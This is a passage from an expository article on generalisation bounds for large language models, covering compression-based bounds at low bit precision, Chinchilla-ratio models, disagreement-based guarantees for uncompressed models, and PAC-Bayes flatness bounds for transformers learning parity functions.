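These results are possible because language models are trained on so much text. Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 32 also lowers the finite-class bound's requirement from eleven examples per weight to about 1.4. According to the review *EfficientLLM* (2025), DeepMind's Gopher has 280 billion weights and trained on about 300 billion tokens, while its Chinchilla has 70 billion weights and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The table compares them with the small Inception network that memorised random labels on CIFAR-10. The last column gives the limit on the gap in the error rate, $\sqrt{k\ln2/(2n)}$, with 4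 bits per weight.

| Model | What counts as an example | Weights per example | Limit on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | picture | 33 | 6.8 |
| Chinchilla | sequence of 1,024 tokens | 51 | 8.4 |
| Gopher | token | 0.93 | 1.14 |
| Chinchilla | token | 0.05 | 0.26 |

If we count sequences, the limit is no more informative for Chinchilla than for the image classifier. Counting tokens makes it informative, but only in the token-level sense, with the contexts fixed. This limit comes from counting parameters, as do the bounds from operator norms alone and the rank-based choice that Sakai and Imaizumi's formula favoured for BERT.

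### Models with twenty tokens per weight

In *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) study models with Chinchilla's ratio of model size to training data. This ratio is close to compute-optimal, the split that gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of computation. The paper replaces Azuma's inequality, which depends on the largest possible loss, with one that also uses how much the losses vary.

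Let $P$ be the number of weights, $b$ the number of bits per weight, and $q=bP\ln2/N$ the storage per token. Leaving out a negligible term for $\delta$, the expected loss of the rounded and smoothed model is at most the original model's training loss plus

$$q\ln K+v\sqrt q+\sqrt{2q}+(\text{loss added by rounding}).$$

Here $v$ measures how far the loss on each token is from the loss expected under the model's own predictions. The term $\sqrt{2q}$ accounts for smoothing. Losses are now in nats, and one nat is 1.44 bits.

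Finzi and colleagues work through an example with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, 3 bits per weight and 20 tokens per weight. They round $q$ to 1/9, and the four terms are about 1.2, 0.03, 0.5 and 0.1, or 1.8 nats in total. Random guessing has a loss of about 11 nats and a typical training loss is about 2, so the bound is informative but almost twice the training loss. The earlier method would give about 2.6 nats for the main term instead of 1.2.

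They evaluated the bound on Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 12 billion weights, rounded to 4 bits. They left out the largest model because rounding damaged it too much. Both $v$ and the loss from rounding shrink as the models grow, which is the basis for the paper's title. But at 4 bits the terms $q\ln K$ and $\sqrt{2q}$ come to about 2 nats at every size, so the bound on the gap improves by only a fraction of a nat.

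A second estimate of $q$ avoids counting weights. Suppose a sender transmits the training text token by token, encoding each token with the current model and then training on it. A receiver who starts with the same model can decode each token and make the same update. At the end, the receiver has both the text and the trained model, and the total message length is the sum of the losses during training. Subtracting the text's code length under the final model gives an estimate of how much information the model contains.

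For Pythia, this estimate grows roughly as the square root of the number of weights, so the information per token falls as models and data grow together. The estimate is higher than the simple count for the Pythia models but should drop below it at 20 to 30 billion weights. The estimate isn't a guarantee, because the subtraction requires a lower limit on the length of the text given the model, and the final model's losses provide only an upper limit, as Finzi and colleagues acknowledge.

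### From the compressed copy to the original

Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, extend such guarantees to the unmodified model. Whenever the original model makes a mistake, either the compressed one makes a mistake too or the two disagree. The original's error rate is therefore at most the bound for the compressed model plus the rate of disagreement, which we can estimate from examples without labels. If the bound is 10 per cent and the estimated disagreement rate is 3 per cent, the original's error rate is at most 13 per cent, plus an allowance for sampling error. This gives a computable version of Negrea and colleagues' idea of a surrogate.

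They tested it on networks including GPT-2 and the smaller language model DistilBERT, which they used to classify product reviews. It would help less with next-token prediction, because any new text already contains the correct next tokens, so we could test the original model on it directly.

Other recent work reduces the number of bits by describing less of the model. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) covers training in which a program checks the model's answers, and counts only the bits needed to describe the change from the pretrained model. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) bounds the generalisation gap for a choice of prompt instead of weights. Describing a prompt of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes 216 nats, which limits the gap to 0.33 with 1,000 examples but only to 1.04 with 100, so small data sets need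 a prior that favours plausible prompts.

*Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) studies models that grade text. It uses a bound with a free parameter that we can adjust after training without penalty, whereas earlier compression bounds for language models fixed this parameter in advance.

### Flat solutions and a direct comparison with norms

If the loss hardly changes when we disturb the weights, we can store them at low precision, using few bits. PAC-Bayes formalises this idea without needing an explicit code. Let $Q$ be the distribution over networks obtained by adding independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to every weight of a network with weights $\theta$, and let the prior be the same distribution centred on zero. The KL divergence between $Q$ and the prior is then $\|\theta\|^2/(2\sigma^2)$. At a flat solution, we can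 choose a large $\sigma$ without raising the loss much, which makes the divergence small.

Lintilhac and Shaikh, in *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, apply this to functions of $T$ bits that are weighted sums of parities. They write down a small transformer that computes the function exactly. It computes each parity from the average of its bits, as in the earlier construction, and a second attention layer adds up the results. Let $A$ be their limit on this network's squared norm and $G$ their limit on its sharpness, so that noise raises the loss by about $G\sigma^2$ at most. The expected loss of the noisy copies of a trained network is then at most about

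$$G\sigma^2+2\sqrt{\frac{s^2}{2n}\Big(\frac{A}{2\sigma^2}+\ln\frac1\delta\Big)},$$

where $s$ measures how much the loss varies between inputs.

The theorem assumes that the trained network fits its training data exactly and that neither its norm nor its sharpness exceeds that of the handwritten network. In the experiments, the trained network's norm and sharpness were both about a hundred times smaller than the handwritten network's. But when training failed on some of the hardest functions, Lintilhac and Shaikh replaced them with others, so the evidence covers only functions that training could fit.

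The formula omits a correction that is needed because noise also changes the sharpness. For ten parities of two bits each in 20-bit strings, they report that the bound becomes informative at about 2 billion examples with the proved correction, and at 8,192 with a correction measured on the handwritten network. They also compare this bound with one of the kind that Edelman and colleagues proved, for the same task and norm limits and a million examples.

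| Bound at a million examples | Value |
|---|---|
| Flatness, without the correction | 0.239 |
| Flatness, with the measured correction | 0.327 |
| Norm-based | 1.01 |

The norm-based figure is the sum of the (2,1)-norms, about 226, times $\sqrt{\ln(dnT)/n}$. It leaves out constants and propagation factors, so the full norm bound would be larger. But the norm bound shrinks as $n^{-1/2}$ and the flatness bound only as $n^{-1/3}$, so the norm bound would become the smaller of the two after several billion examples.

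The comparison also depends on $s$. Lintilhac and Shaikh measured values of $s$ between 0.01 and 0.1 and used 0.01. With $s = 0.1$, the flatness formula gives 1.11 even without the correction, which is worse than the norm bound.

If the ten parities have equal weights within the paper's limit, always answering the average gives a squared-error loss of at most 0.25, so the flatness bound of 0.327 doesn't show that the transformer has learned anything about the parities. At 8,192 examples the bound's formula gives about 1.19 before any correction, which is below the largest possible loss but far above the loss from always answering the average.

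### What do these bounds explain?

For large language models, the bounds give a reason why low training loss isn't just memorisation. At 4 bits per weight and 20 training tokens per weight, a model can store 0.2 bits per token, while a random token from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries 15.6 bits. Such a model couldn't memorise random text, so most of its success on real text must come from regularities. The Inception network had 33 weights per picture, so it had no such limit. The bound on the generalisation gap would be about the same for real and random text, but the training loss would differ.

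Compression also gives some evidence about what models store. Lotfi and colleagues trained GPT-2 models on number sequences generated by simple formulas and on random ones. When they rounded the weights more coarsely, recall of the random sequences deteriorated much faster than recall of the structured ones. They also computed bounds for Markov chains, which predict the next token from the last few tokens by counting. The best bound was 10.5 bits, compared with 7.6 for GPT-2, so short-range token statistics alone can't account for GPT-2's bound.

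We learn less from the bounds about why training finds compressible models. Finzi and colleagues link easier rounding in larger models to the shape of the loss around the trained weights, but say that this shape remains unexplained. Their message-length argument starts from the observed loss curve, so it can't explain why the loss falls as it does.

The flatness approach starts from the task instead. It predicts that the gap widens with the number of parities and the number of bits in each, which agrees with the measured gaps. It also predicts that the parity of a long string is much easier to learn step by step than in one pass. But it assumes, without showing why, that training finds a sufficiently small and flat solution.
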